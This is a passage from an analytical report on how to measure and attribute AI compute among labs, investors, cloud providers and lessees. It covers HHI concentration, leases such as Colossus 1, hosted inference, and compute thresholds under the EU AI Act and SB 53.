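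The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined whether any of these partnerships amounted to a merger. British law recognises three levels of control, the lowest being "material influence" over a company's policy. In March 2025, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained the next level, de facto control, so there was no new merger to review. In November 2024, it found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. In September 2024, it closed the Amazon case without deciding how much influence Amazon had, because Anthropic's British business was too small to meet the legal thresholds.

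In a January 2025 staff report, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined the terms of the same three partnerships. Besides shares, the investors had obtained various rights to be consulted, to receive part of the lab's revenue or to have some exclusivity. The labs had committed to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud services. Staff warned that such terms could affect other developers' access to computing power and make it harder for a lab to change supplier. The report did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

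The main argument for assigning part of a lab's compute to its investors is that they profit when the lab succeeds and often have some say in what it does. A count that ignores Microsoft's stake in OpenAI leaves out one of the company's most important positions in AI. Microsoft put that stake at roughly 27 per cent after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Assigning Microsoft the same share of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e would add about 470,000 H100e to its use, equal to 3 per cent of the world's operating compute.

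Crediting an investor with a fraction of a lab's compute equal to its stake has several problems. A shareholder with 27 per cent of a company cannot direct 27 per cent of its chips. If Microsoft's share is first measured by the chips it owns, that count already includes those it rents to OpenAI, so adding a fraction of OpenAI's compute would count some chips twice. The fraction also changes whenever the lab sells new shares, even though no chips have moved. The CMA's findings also suggest that influence does not rise in proportion to investment. The CMA dates Microsoft's material influence over OpenAI to 2019, when Microsoft had invested only $1 billion, and the far larger investments that followed did not raise that influence to the next level of control.

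Reported stakes can be unreliable too. Cen and colleagues found that in February 2026 one outlet described a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, while another reported that Nvidia was close to investing about $20 billion. An analyst relying on announcements could be off by a factor of five.

It is therefore better to leave the lab's compute undivided and list the investor's stake beside it, together with any known rights over chips. Dividing it by ownership stake makes sense in a study of who gains or loses financially from the lab's success, but not in a study of who can train which models. Chip ownership may also change more directly, through sales. Epoch AI assigns all TPUs to Google in its *Methodology* but plans to revisit this because Broadcom intends to sell them to outside customers such as Anthropic. Anthropic would own any chips it bought this way,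 regardless of the size of Google's stake.

### Licence-and-hire deals

Some companies have acquired a competitor's staff and a licence to its technology without buying the company. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the employees of the chatbot developer Inflection AI, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and paid to license Inflection's models. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that hiring the team and licensing the models together amounted to a merger, but cleared it that September because it did not expect it to harm competition.

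Inflection had announced in 2023 that it was building a cluster of 22,000 H100s with CoreWeave and Nvidia. Microsoft's announcement of the hires did not mention those chips, and Inflection stayed in business with a new focus on corporate customers. Without evidence that the rental contract was transferred, an analyst should leave the capacity with Inflection and mark it as uncertain, even if the deal legally counts as a merger.

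It was clearer who kept the compute when Nvidia made a similar deal with Groq, a designer of inference chips, in December 2025. Groq's founder and other senior staff joined Nvidia, which took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology. Groq said it would continue as an independent company and run its cloud service without interruption. The chips behind that service therefore stayed with Groq.

Team hires mainly change who uses compute. Researchers who join a large company start running experiments on its chips, so its lab's share of use may rise while the company's share of ownership stays the same. Suppose a team that had used 20,000 H100e moves to a hyperscaler and gets the same amount there. The hyperscaler's lab gains 20,000 H100e from the company's other work. The team's former employer still has its 20,000 available, even if many are now idle, so a dataset that counts available chips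 will show no fall. The former employer's share will drop only if it later gives up its lease.

### How much a merger raises concentration

Regulators commonly measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all companies in a market. The HHI is 100², or 10,000, when one company has the whole market, and 10 × 10², or 1,000, when ten companies have 10 per cent each.

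If two companies with shares *a* and *b* merge, they contribute *a*² + *b*² to the index before the merger and (*a* + *b*)² after it. Since (*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + 2*ab* + *b*², the rise is:

Change in HHI = 2*ab*

The rise depends only on the two companies' shares, so an analyst can calculate it without knowing the other companies' shares. But those two shares depend on the total. A hypothetical merger of Meta's lab with SpaceXAI, the fourth and fifth largest of the five labs by compute used, shows how much the total matters.

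| | Five labs only (6.1 million H100e) | All operating compute (16 million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's share | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI's share | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| HHI before the merger | 2,219 | at least 325 |
| Rise in HHI | 326 | 48 |
| HHI after the merger | 2,545 | at least 373 |

The right-hand column gives only minimum levels because nobody knows how many actors use the remaining 62 per cent of the world's compute, or in what proportions. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, treats unnamed companies the same way, counting them towards the market total but adding no squared term for them. This amounts to assuming they are all tiny. If a single actor used the whole 62 per cent, the index before the merger would be about 4,100.

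Under their 2023 merger guidelines, the FTC and the US Department of Justice presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. The companies can try to rebut the presumption. The FTC's chairman confirmed in February 2025 that the guidelines remained in effect, and Akimitsu still treated 1,800 as the current threshold in August 2026. The Meta deal meets both conditions if shares are measured among the five labs, but not if they are measured against all operating compute, because it then raises the HHI by only 48 points.

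This difference persists across the uncertainty in the labs' compute. Moving both Meta and SpaceXAI from the bottom to the top of Epoch AI's 90 per cent ranges gives a rise of 26 to 90 points on the world total, which is always below 100. Among the five labs, with the other three held at their central estimates, the rise is 208 to 488 points, which is always above 100. An analyst trying to settle the question would therefore learn more from considering how to define the market than from better chip counts.

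Neither market is obviously right. The world total includes chips used to choose advertisements, run scientific simulations or serve companies with no interest in frontier models. Meta's lab and SpaceXAI do not compete with most of these users, so this total understates the importance of their merger. The five-lab total leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers, so the shares of the labs it includes are too big.

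For the merger to raise the HHI by less than 100 points, the missing labs would need to use about 4.9 million H100e, more than OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic combined. That seems unlikely. But if they used only 1.2 million H100e, divided among many small developers, the HHI after the merger would be below 1,800. If one lab used all 1.2 million, it would still be about 2,050. So in a market for frontier development, the rise in the HHI would probably be large enough for the presumption, but the HHI after the merger might not be.

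Akimitsu suggests drawing a market's boundary where it becomes hard for customers to substitute one product for another. This rule is sensible, but it would produce different markets for different purposes. A business that wants a chatbot can choose among many models, including ones that use little compute, while a government that wants to know who could carry out the largest training runs has few developers to consider. In a real merger case, the agencies would also look at sales, for which compute is at best a proxy. Akimitsu also cites economists who warn that a market can become concentrated because efficient companies win customers, so a high HHI does not by itself show that competition has weakened.

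Adjusting the HHI can account for a minority stake better than assigning the investor a fraction of the chips. O'Brien and Salop (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, did this for investors that hold shares in competitors. If a company owns a fraction *β* of a rival but has no control over it, the index rises by *βab*, instead of the 2*ab* for a full merger. Google owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic, without voting rights, according to court documents reported in the press in 2025. Among the five labs, a full merger of DeepMind and Anthropic would add about 1,000 points, while this stake adds about 70. The method treats the stake as weakening the incentive to compete and doesn't change either lab's compute total. The formula was designed for shares of output, so it is only a rough guide for compute.

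### What published HHI estimates count

Recent estimates of concentration in AI differ widely because they count different things. The table's last column shows 10,000 divided by the HHI, which is the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same HHI.

| Source | What it counts | HHI | Equal-sized companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akimitsu | Cloud infrastructure revenue, 2025 | 1,410 | 7 |
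| Akimitsu | Use of models through OpenRouter, July 2026 | about 1,150 | 9 |
| Akimitsu | Frontier models released, by developer, 2025 | about 490 | 20 |
| Cen and colleagues | Reported compute and hardware ties between companies | 540 | 18 |
| Calculated from Epoch AI's estimates | Compute used by five labs, December 2025 | 2,219 | 4.5 |

The first four do not measure compute shares. Akimitsu calls cloud revenue a proxy for installed capacity. That revenue includes ordinary storage and software hosting and leaves out the chips that Meta and Google use internally. OpenRouter passes developers' requests to many different models, and its customers may differ from those who go directly to OpenAI or Google. A count of released models gives a small model the same weight as one that took a hundred times as much compute to train.

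Cen and colleagues count relationships, such as supply contracts or partnerships, and calculate each company's share of them. A company with one enormous contract can therefore have a smaller share than one with ten minor partnerships. They expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration. (They report the index on a scale from 0 to 1, so their 0.054 becomes 540 here.) They also had to decide whether to count Google DeepMind as a separate organisation, and chose to merge it into Google.

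Epoch AI's figures can be used to calculate a lower limit on the index for ownership of AI chips. Google owned about 25 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and the other four hyperscalers (Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) together owned about 46 per cent. The index is lowest if those four had equal shares of 11.5 per cent, which gives 25² + 4 × 11.5², or about 1,150, before adding anything for smaller owners. The true figure must be higher, because the four did not own equal amounts.

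## Counting rented, resold and pooled cloud capacity

The hyperscalers at the top of the ownership figures rent out many of their chips, and some also rent chips from others. Several companies can therefore truthfully include the same chip in their capacity. An analyst who adds up those capacities will report more compute than exists.

### Following one fleet through five companies

Suppose a financing company borrows money to buy 100,000 H100e and leases them to a neocloud. The neocloud installs them in a building it rents from a data-centre owner. A hyperscaler rents the whole fleet from the neocloud, keeps 40,000 H100e for its own products and rents the other 60,000 to a lab. The table shows this hypothetical fleet in thousands of H100e.

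| Company | Owns | Rents from others | Rents to others | Has for its own work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financing company | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Data-centre owner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neocloud | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Hyperscaler | 0 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Lab | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 260 | 260 | 100 |

The last column comes from a simple sum:

Compute for own work = owned + rented from others − rented to others

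Adding up the companies' own announcements could give a total of 360,000 H100e, because the financing company, the neocloud and the hyperscaler could each claim the same 100,000 and the lab could claim 60,000. The data-centre owner has no chips, but it may publish the building's power capacity. An analyst who converts those megawatts into H100e would count the fleet again.

Rentals cancel out across all companies, so the total number of chips companies have for their own work must equal the total they own. If the users' total exceeds the owners' total on the same date, the analyst has counted some chips twice. A lower users' total is normal, because most datasets leave out many users.

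Real chains are becoming almost as long. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, outside partners will provide the land, power and buildings and manage the data centres, while Anthropic leases the compute (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Broadcom will lease Google-designed TPUs to Anthropic for about $161 billion (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321 billion of leases that had not yet started. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) adds that Anthropic's promise to pay allows the other companies to finance the construction.

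Epoch AI assigns every TPU to Google, which will not work for these leases. The chips will belong to Broadcom or to whoever finances them, and Anthropic will only use them.

Epoch AI's owner dataset avoids double counting by dividing the total number of chips sold among their buyers. If Microsoft rents a chip from a neocloud, the chip counts only toward the neocloud's total.

Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from the publishing arm of an AI investment firm, lists known clusters of Nvidia chips by owner or operator and does not count them again under their tenants. This also prevents double counting, but it leaves out many chips. The index contains about 461,000 working Hopper chips, whereas Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million outside China by October 2025. Colossus 1, which the index lists at 200,000 Hoppers, makes up 43 per cent of the index's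 Hopper total but less than 5 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate. The index is therefore useful for looking up a particular cluster, but its total is a poor denominator for a compute share.

### Colossus 1

In May 2026, SpaceX leased all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. The site has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, a mix of H100s, H200s and GB200s, according to SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic gave the same number in its announcement and put the power capacity at more than 300 megawatts. Epoch AI counts the site as about 300,000 H100e.

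The power figure supports that conversion. At the rates given earlier, 300 MW would run about 207,000 H100e if all the chips were H100s and about 363,000 if all were GB200s. A mixed site's total should fall between the two, as Epoch AI's figure does.

The table applies the lease to the December 2025 estimates, in millions of H100e. This is illustrative, because both labs had grown by the time the lease began.

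| | Anthropic | SpaceXAI | Anthropic ÷ SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used, before the lease | 1.190 | 0.615 | 1.9 |
| Used, after the lease | 1.490 | 0.315 | 4.7 |
| Used, if the analyst counts the site for both | 1.490 | 0.615 | 2.4 |
| Owned, before and after | almost none | about 0.55 | – |

The lease moves 300,000 H100e from SpaceXAI to Anthropic, while SpaceXAI keeps Colossus 2 and its smaller sites. Because the transfer raises one lab's total and lowers the other's, Anthropic goes from having about twice as much compute as SpaceXAI to almost five times as much. A table that counts compute by owner doesn't show this change.

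Counting the site for both labs would raise the five-lab total from 6.1 to 6.4 million H100e, or from 38 to 40 per cent of the world's operating compute. It would also halve the apparent gap between Anthropic and SpaceXAI. An analyst could easily make this error by updating Anthropic's entry after the announcement but not SpaceXAI's.

The shift is large even allowing for the uncertainty in the original estimates. With the two labs at opposite ends of their 90 per cent ranges, the ratio is between 1.2 and 3.1 before the lease and between 2.9 and 8.0 after it, so the two intervals barely overlap.

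A lease can also raise concentration as much as a merger. If a lab with share *b* hands over *t* percentage points to a lab with share *a*, the HHI changes as follows:

Change in HHI = 2*t*(*a* − *b* + *t*)

Before the lease, Anthropic had 19.4 per cent of the five labs' compute and SpaceXAI had 10.0 per cent, including 4.9 points from Colossus 1. Moving those 4.9 points to Anthropic raises the HHI of compute use by about 140 points, from 2,219 to 2,359. If Anthropic had instead leased the same share to SpaceXAI, the HHI would have fallen by about 44 points. An analyst who tracks concentration only through mergers would miss either change.

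How much work SpaceXAI gave up is less certain. SpaceX described the deal to investors as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, and it was moving its own training to Colossus 2. If half of Colossus 1 had been idle, the compute SpaceXAI was using would have fallen by only 150,000 H100e. In a count of available compute, all 300,000 H100e should still move from SpaceXAI to Anthropic.

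The lease also covers part of Colossus 2, but adding that part to the table would understate SpaceXAI's remaining compute. SpaceX's June prospectus gave a total of about 325,000 GPUs across the two sites, which leaves about 105,000 at Colossus 2. If these are all GB200s, each with about 2.5 times an H100's peak speed, they come to roughly 260,000 H100e. Colossus 2 had about 250,000 H100e in operation at the end of 2025. Subtracting the leased part from that figure would leave SpaceXAI with almost nothing there, although SpaceX has been adding chips at the site all year. The calculation needs a capacity figure from the same period as the lease.

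### Who controls the leased chips

Anthropic decides what runs on Colossus 1, and SpaceX owns it. The control test depends on how quickly SpaceX could take it back.

The published terms have changed twice. SpaceX's 20 May filing, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), said Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while capacity was being added. Either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. SpaceX's final prospectus in June added that neither side could give notice during the first three months. Anthropic's own stock-market filing in October described a much larger deal. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings.

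| | June 2026 terms | October 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full delivery | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Total | $44–46 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
| First date for notice | about August 2026 | January and March 2027 |
| Earliest exit | early November 2026 | early April and late May 2027 |

(The October terms have two dates because there are two agreements.)

SpaceX could not lawfully withdraw the capacity at will under either version. From November 2026, Anthropic can count on it for at least another four months, which is long enough to matter in a race. At a third of peak speed, 300,000 H100e could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about a month, so Anthropic could finish about three during the notice period alone.

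The result of the control test therefore depends on the forecaster's time horizon. The site counts as Anthropic's in a forecast for the next three months, but either company could be using it at the end of 2027, so a forecast for that date should show both possibilities.

SpaceX is also unlikely to give up Anthropic's business lightly, because it would lose so much revenue. According to Business Today's *SpaceX's AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*, one customer provided 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic.

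On the other hand, SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June that it could easily redeploy the chips to other customers or use them for its own models. SpaceX had a reason to stress this because, as Cape Fear Advisors explain, it was arguing that it did not depend on the contracts and so did not have to file them in full. But its claim that it could redeploy the chips was believable, because Google signed a lease for other SpaceX chips four days later.

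Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon work differently. Anthropic cannot leave them unless the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to correct it, according to Tom's Hardware, and it owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses the capacity. These terms bind Anthropic but may not bind the suppliers equally. In its filing, Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers are also competitors and could put their own compute needs first.

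### SpaceX's lease to Google

Google, the largest owner of AI compute, now rents from SpaceX too. Cape Fear Advisors reports in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that, under an agreement of 5 June 2026, Google pays $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs. Google could cancel, or take fewer chips for a lower fee, if SpaceX missed a 30 September deadline and a one-month grace period. After the end of the year, either side can leave on 90 days' notice.

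The Next Web reports that Google called the lease "bridge capacity" for growing demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses. Epoch AI counts Gemini's compute as DeepMind's, so the leased chips would count toward DeepMind's share in a table of users. In a table of owners, they would count toward SpaceX's share, and Google's would not change.

The addition could change the ranking. If the GPUs are as fast as H100s, they add 110,000 H100e to DeepMind. If they are as fast as GB200s, they add about 275,000. On the December 2025 base, DeepMind's total would rise from 1.58 million to between 1.69 and 1.86 million, compared with 1.74 million for OpenAI.

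The two SpaceX leases also show that estimating chips from spending can be unreliable. Under the June terms, Anthropic was to pay about $3,800 a month per GPU, while Google pays about $8,400. Google may be getting newer chips, and its fee also covers other equipment. Anthropic's new fee of $3.1 billion a month would pay for about 810,000 GPUs at its old rate, or 370,000 at Google's. Until one of the companies publishes a count, analysts should report that whole range or leave the extension out.

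SpaceX also rents capacity to a third developer, Reflection AI. Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) describes the business as closer to a cloud provider's than an AI lab's. SpaceX had 1.7 GW of computing capacity at the end of September, according to Fakti.bg's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue*. That figure includes everything SpaceX rents out, so it isn't directly comparable to the 1.9 GW that OpenAI had nine months earlier, which measures what a lab could use. Colossus 1 alone accounts for more than a sixth of SpaceX's 1.7 GW.

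### Hosted inference

When a business buys access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft's chips answer the requests and OpenAI receives part of the revenue. Amazon and Google sell Anthropic's models in a similar way. These chips do not appear in the labs' own power or spending figures, so the base estimates leave them out.

In a May 2026 article, Epoch AI estimated from OpenAI's revenue and inference use that this compute might add about 25 per cent to OpenAI's total, and at most 50 per cent. Its estimate for Anthropic was also about 25 per cent. Epoch AI's later documentation gives a more cautious figure, so 25 per cent is better read as a high estimate than a central one.

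Adding 25 per cent would raise OpenAI from 1.74 to 2.18 million H100e and Anthropic from 1.19 to 1.49 million. The two increases total about 730,000 H100e, nearly 5 per cent of the world's operating compute. Anthropic's increase happens to be almost exactly the size of Colossus 1.

One reason to include these chips is that they do work customers want because of the lab's model, and the lab shares the revenue. Another is consistency with DeepMind's total of 1.58 million H100e, which includes about 600,000 that serve Gemini to business customers through Google's cloud. Leaving out the equivalent chips for OpenAI understates its lead over DeepMind, giving 10 per cent instead of 38 per cent.

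The main reason to exclude Microsoft's chips from OpenAI's share is that OpenAI doesn't control how they are used. Google can move the chips that serve Gemini to a training run, though this would hurt its business somewhat. The comparison with DeepMind is therefore weaker for questions about research than about sales.

Anthropic's accounts provide a rough check on the 25 per cent figure. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware calculates that at most 27 per cent of this went to serving paying customers. If cloud companies provided another 25 per cent on top of Anthropic's total compute, they would be doing almost half of all the computing for Claude's paying customers. In the first half of 2025, when up to 44 per cent went to serving, their share would have been a little over a third. Either share is possible, but would make the clouds a very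 large sales channel.

In its accounts, Anthropic records cloud resellers' cut under sales and marketing, not under the cost of serving customers. If that cut pays for the resellers' chips, analysts who work from Anthropic's compute spending will miss part of the cost of running Claude.

Hosted inference should have its own line next to the lab's total. An analyst who adds it to OpenAI's total must also subtract it from Microsoft's assumed use, or the same chips will be counted twice.

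### Announced, contracted and operating capacity

AI companies announce capacity years before it exists. Air Street Press counts chips separately depending on whether they are deployed, being installed or only announced. For Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell systems (the GB200 and GB300), it found about 100,000 chips deployed, 309,000 being installed and 1.66 million announced in July 2026, so fewer than 5 per cent of the total were working.

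The choice of stage can make two labs look nearly equal or very far apart.

| Capacity in gigawatts | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI ÷ Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating, end of 2025 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Contracted, where the deal states gigawatts, July 2026 | 26 | 6 | 4.3 |
| Operating, end of 2026, outside forecasts | 5–6 | 5–6 | about 1 |

The first row combines OpenAI's disclosure with OpenAI's estimate for Anthropic. The second comes from Air Street Press, and the third from forecasts that Epoch AI cites.

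OpenAI's 26 GW consists of 10 GW of Nvidia systems, 6 GW from AMD and 10 GW of custom Broadcom chips, which had not yet shipped at volume. These are mostly chip supply deals, and the chips still need buildings and power. When OpenAI also leases a data centre, the lease may cover some of the same gigawatts, and adding the two would then count that capacity twice. Anthropic's 6 GW is too low, because Amazon and Google have disclosed only part of their agreements with the company in gigawatts. Most of the gap in the second row could therefore come from how the companies write their announcements.

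Measuring contracts in dollars is no easier. Anthropic's filings have produced at least three totals:

- An amended version commits at least $276 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.
- Forlini puts all future commitments for compute and infrastructure at $542–567 billion.
- Tom's Hardware adds up every deal that the original filing names and gets about $782–807 billion.

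The lowest total covers only guaranteed minimum payments to three suppliers. The highest total also includes Broadcom's leases and combines minimum payments, maximum payments and estimates. The SpaceX deal contributes its full $120.5 billion, although Anthropic could leave in 2027 after paying a fraction of that.

A company can firmly commit to buying cloud capacity before the chips are in service. Sean points out that Anthropic pays the cloud providers only as they deliver the capacity. Its contracts with Google and Amazon run to 2033 and 2036, and much of the money will therefore buy chips that haven't been made yet. Anthropic and Amazon agreed on several gigawatts in April 2026 and aimed to have 1 GW of that, using Trainium chips, running by the end of the year.

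Statements of interest are even weaker evidence. In November, Elon Musk claimed that Anthropic wanted another 10 GW from SpaceX (Seyfferth 2026, *Musk*). That is about six times the capacity SpaceX had in September. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski 2026) reports a similar claim about Google. Neither claim is a contract, so neither should affect a compute share.

A forecaster can list contracted capacity alongside the operating share, grouped by expected delivery date and discounted for delays and cancellation rights. Past installation rates are a better guide to the size of that discount than the companies' targets.

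### Joint ventures and shared clusters

When companies build a data centre together, their shares in the building may be a poor guide to how to divide its chips between them. In October 2025, Meta announced that funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, would own 80 per cent of the joint venture behind its Hyperion data centre, and Meta 20 per cent. The venture pays for the buildings and their power and cooling systems, and Meta leases them. Meta's stake may not cover the chips, so it is a weak basis for crediting Meta with a fifth of them.

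Some ventures own their chips. Suppose a venture has 400,000 H100e and rents them all to a technology company that holds 20 per cent of its shares. Investors hold the rest. Dividing the capacity by shareholding gives the technology company 80,000 H100e and the investors 320,000, while Epoch AI's usual rule gives the technology company all 400,000. Epoch AI's figure suits a study of AI development because the investors have no models to train.

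When two labs share a venture, the analyst should split its compute according to the capacity each lab is entitled to use. If each lab owns half of a venture with 400,000 H100e, but one has a right to 70 per cent of the capacity, that lab has 280,000 H100e for its own work and the other has 120,000. Counting the full 400,000 for each lab would repeat the Colossus 1 error.

Partners can also take turns using a shared cluster. If three labs share 90,000 H100e and each has all of it for four months a year, each averages 30,000. That average is the right figure for a lab's share of compute over the year, but it understates the largest model each lab can train, because a lab can use all 90,000 for one training run during its turn. The same problem would arise in measuring the compute of governments that pool it.

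Joint training also requires distinguishing the organisation responsible for a model from those that supplied the compute. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models explain who counts as a model's "provider", the party with legal duties under the EU AI Act. When a consortium has a model developed and places it on the market, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator, but may be the consortium itself, depending on the case.

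Under the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a coordinator supplies 0.2×10²⁵ FLOP and two partners supply 0.5×10²⁵ each. The total is 1.2×10²⁵, so the model crosses the threshold. The coordinator would normally have to meet the provider's duties, even though it supplied only a sixth of the compute.

Compute shares should count each partner's chips as its own. Crediting them all to the coordinator would overstate its fleet, since its role is administrative. The compute each partner contributes is also small compared with the labs' fleets. At a third of peak speed, a partner with 10,000 H100e could supply its 0.5×10²⁵ FLOP in about nine days and then return to its own work.

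## Counting compute when model weights are published

When a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone who downloads them can skip the training run that produced them. Downloaders don't get access to the developer's chips, though, and they still need chips to run or modify the model.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, illustrates how many chips it can take to run an open-weight model. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Kimi technical blog. They fill 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits each, or half that at 4 bits. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy at 8 bits needs at least 35 H100s, and more once it has to handle users' requests. Few businesses own a cluster of that size, so most would have to rent one.

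A company's compute share counts the chips it has now and leaves out training that someone else has paid for. Suppose a company with 1,000 H100e downloads a model that took 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its share of the world's 16 million operating H100e stays below 0.01 per cent, but the same training run would have taken about 53 days on its own chips at a third of peak speed. A lab with a million H100e would have needed about 76 minutes at the same fraction of peak speed. Publication therefore saves small developers far more time than large ones. Both also avoid the experiments that led to the original run.

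An analyst should distinguish between who controls chips now and who benefits from compute already used. Counting chips measures only current control, so measuring who benefits requires a rule for assigning training compute.

### Three ways to assign training compute

Suppose the developer publishes that model, and two firms, A and B, each use another 1.2×10²⁴ FLOP to train their own versions. The three companies have used 5.4×10²⁴ FLOP in total. An analyst could assign all of it to the original developer, assign each firm only the compute it added, or credit each model with its whole lineage, meaning all the compute that went into its weights. The table gives the results in units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

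| | All to the original developer | Added compute only | Whole lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | 5.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Firm A | 0 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| Firm B | 0 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| Total | 5.4 | 5.4 | 11.4 |
| Original developer's share | 100% | 56% | 26% |

Only the middle column records the computing each company did, so it is the right one for measuring spending or the work done on each company's chips. The first column counts operations that ran on other firms' chips toward the original developer's total, but it could still suit a study of how much work depends on one family of models.

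The lineage column is useful for comparing individual models, because firm A's model really did take 4.2×10²⁴ FLOP to produce. But its figures should never be added up. The total counts the base run three times and leaves the developer that did most of the work with the smallest share. With *n* derivative models, the error is:

Lineage total − actual compute = *n* × compute of the base model

The error can be very large because small modifications are common and take little compute. If 1,000 users each used 10²¹ FLOP to adapt the base model, actual compute would be 4×10²⁴ FLOP, but the lineage total would be about 3×10²⁷, roughly 750 times too high.

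Double counting can also happen within one company. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). An estimate of Moonshot's total that adds up the training compute of each model it has released will count K3's training run twice.

### The EU's one-third rule

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider with duties of its own. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A third of 3×10²⁴ is 1×10²⁴, so firms A and B both exceed that threshold.

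The European Commission says in its answers to common questions that a modifier need only document its changes and the new training data, and that most modifications will fall below the threshold. It made the threshold relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model.

A firm close to the threshold may not know whether it has crossed it. The guidelines accept estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, so a reported 1.2×10²⁴ FLOP could mean anything from 0.84×10²⁴ to 1.56×10²⁴. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the base model's compute, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the base model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it does not. For A and B, that would lower the threshold from 1×10²⁴ to about 3.3×10²², a factor of 30.

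The guidelines use added compute to decide whether a modifier is a provider, but they also count the compute used to train the inherited weights when deciding whether a model passes the 10²⁵ threshold and is presumed to pose systemic risk. The derivatives made by A and B total 4.2×10²⁴ each, so both stay below it. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

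### Does a modifier inherit compute under SB 53?

California's SB 53 regulates developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose one company trains a base model with 9×10²⁵ operations and another trains it further with 2×10²⁵. Neither company has used 10²⁶ operations, but the finished model has been trained with a total of 1.1×10²⁶.

The statute's counting clause covers compute from the original training run and from any later modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". It doesn't require the preceding model to be the developer's own. On its own, the clause makes the modified model a frontier model.

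It is less clear whether the second company is a frontier developer, because the text can support either reading. The definition of that term is based on how much computing power "the person has used, or intends to use" to train the model, and this company used only 2×10²⁵. However, the same definition refers back to the counting clause, which includes the original run.

The narrower reading seems better. Under the broader one, a small firm that made a modest but material change to an open model trained with 1.5×10²⁶ operations would become a frontier developer, with the same reporting duties as the company that trained the model. But the narrower reading also has an awkward result. In the 9-plus-2 example, there would be a frontier model but no frontier developer, although a single company that carried out both runs would clearly be one.

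The EU guidelines could leave a similar gap at a tenth of the scale. If a firm adds 2×10²⁴ FLOP to a base model trained with 9×10²⁴, the total exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. But the modification is only 22 per cent of the original compute, so the firm is not a provider under the one-third test. The Commission could still designate the model as a systemic risk or find the change significant for another reason.

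### Composer and Kimi

Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026, before SpaceX bought the company. Users soon found that Cursor had built it from Kimi K2.5, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Cursor's launch post had not mentioned this and that a co-founder later called the omission "a miss". Anyone relying on the launch post could have counted Composer 2 as a model trained from scratch.

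The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor built Composer 2 from K2.5, which it chose after testing candidates for coding knowledge and running speed. K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses 32 billion of them for each token, or chunk of text. Cursor first trained it further on a large body of data, mostly code, using Nvidia B300 chips. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts software tasks and receives rewards for good solutions.

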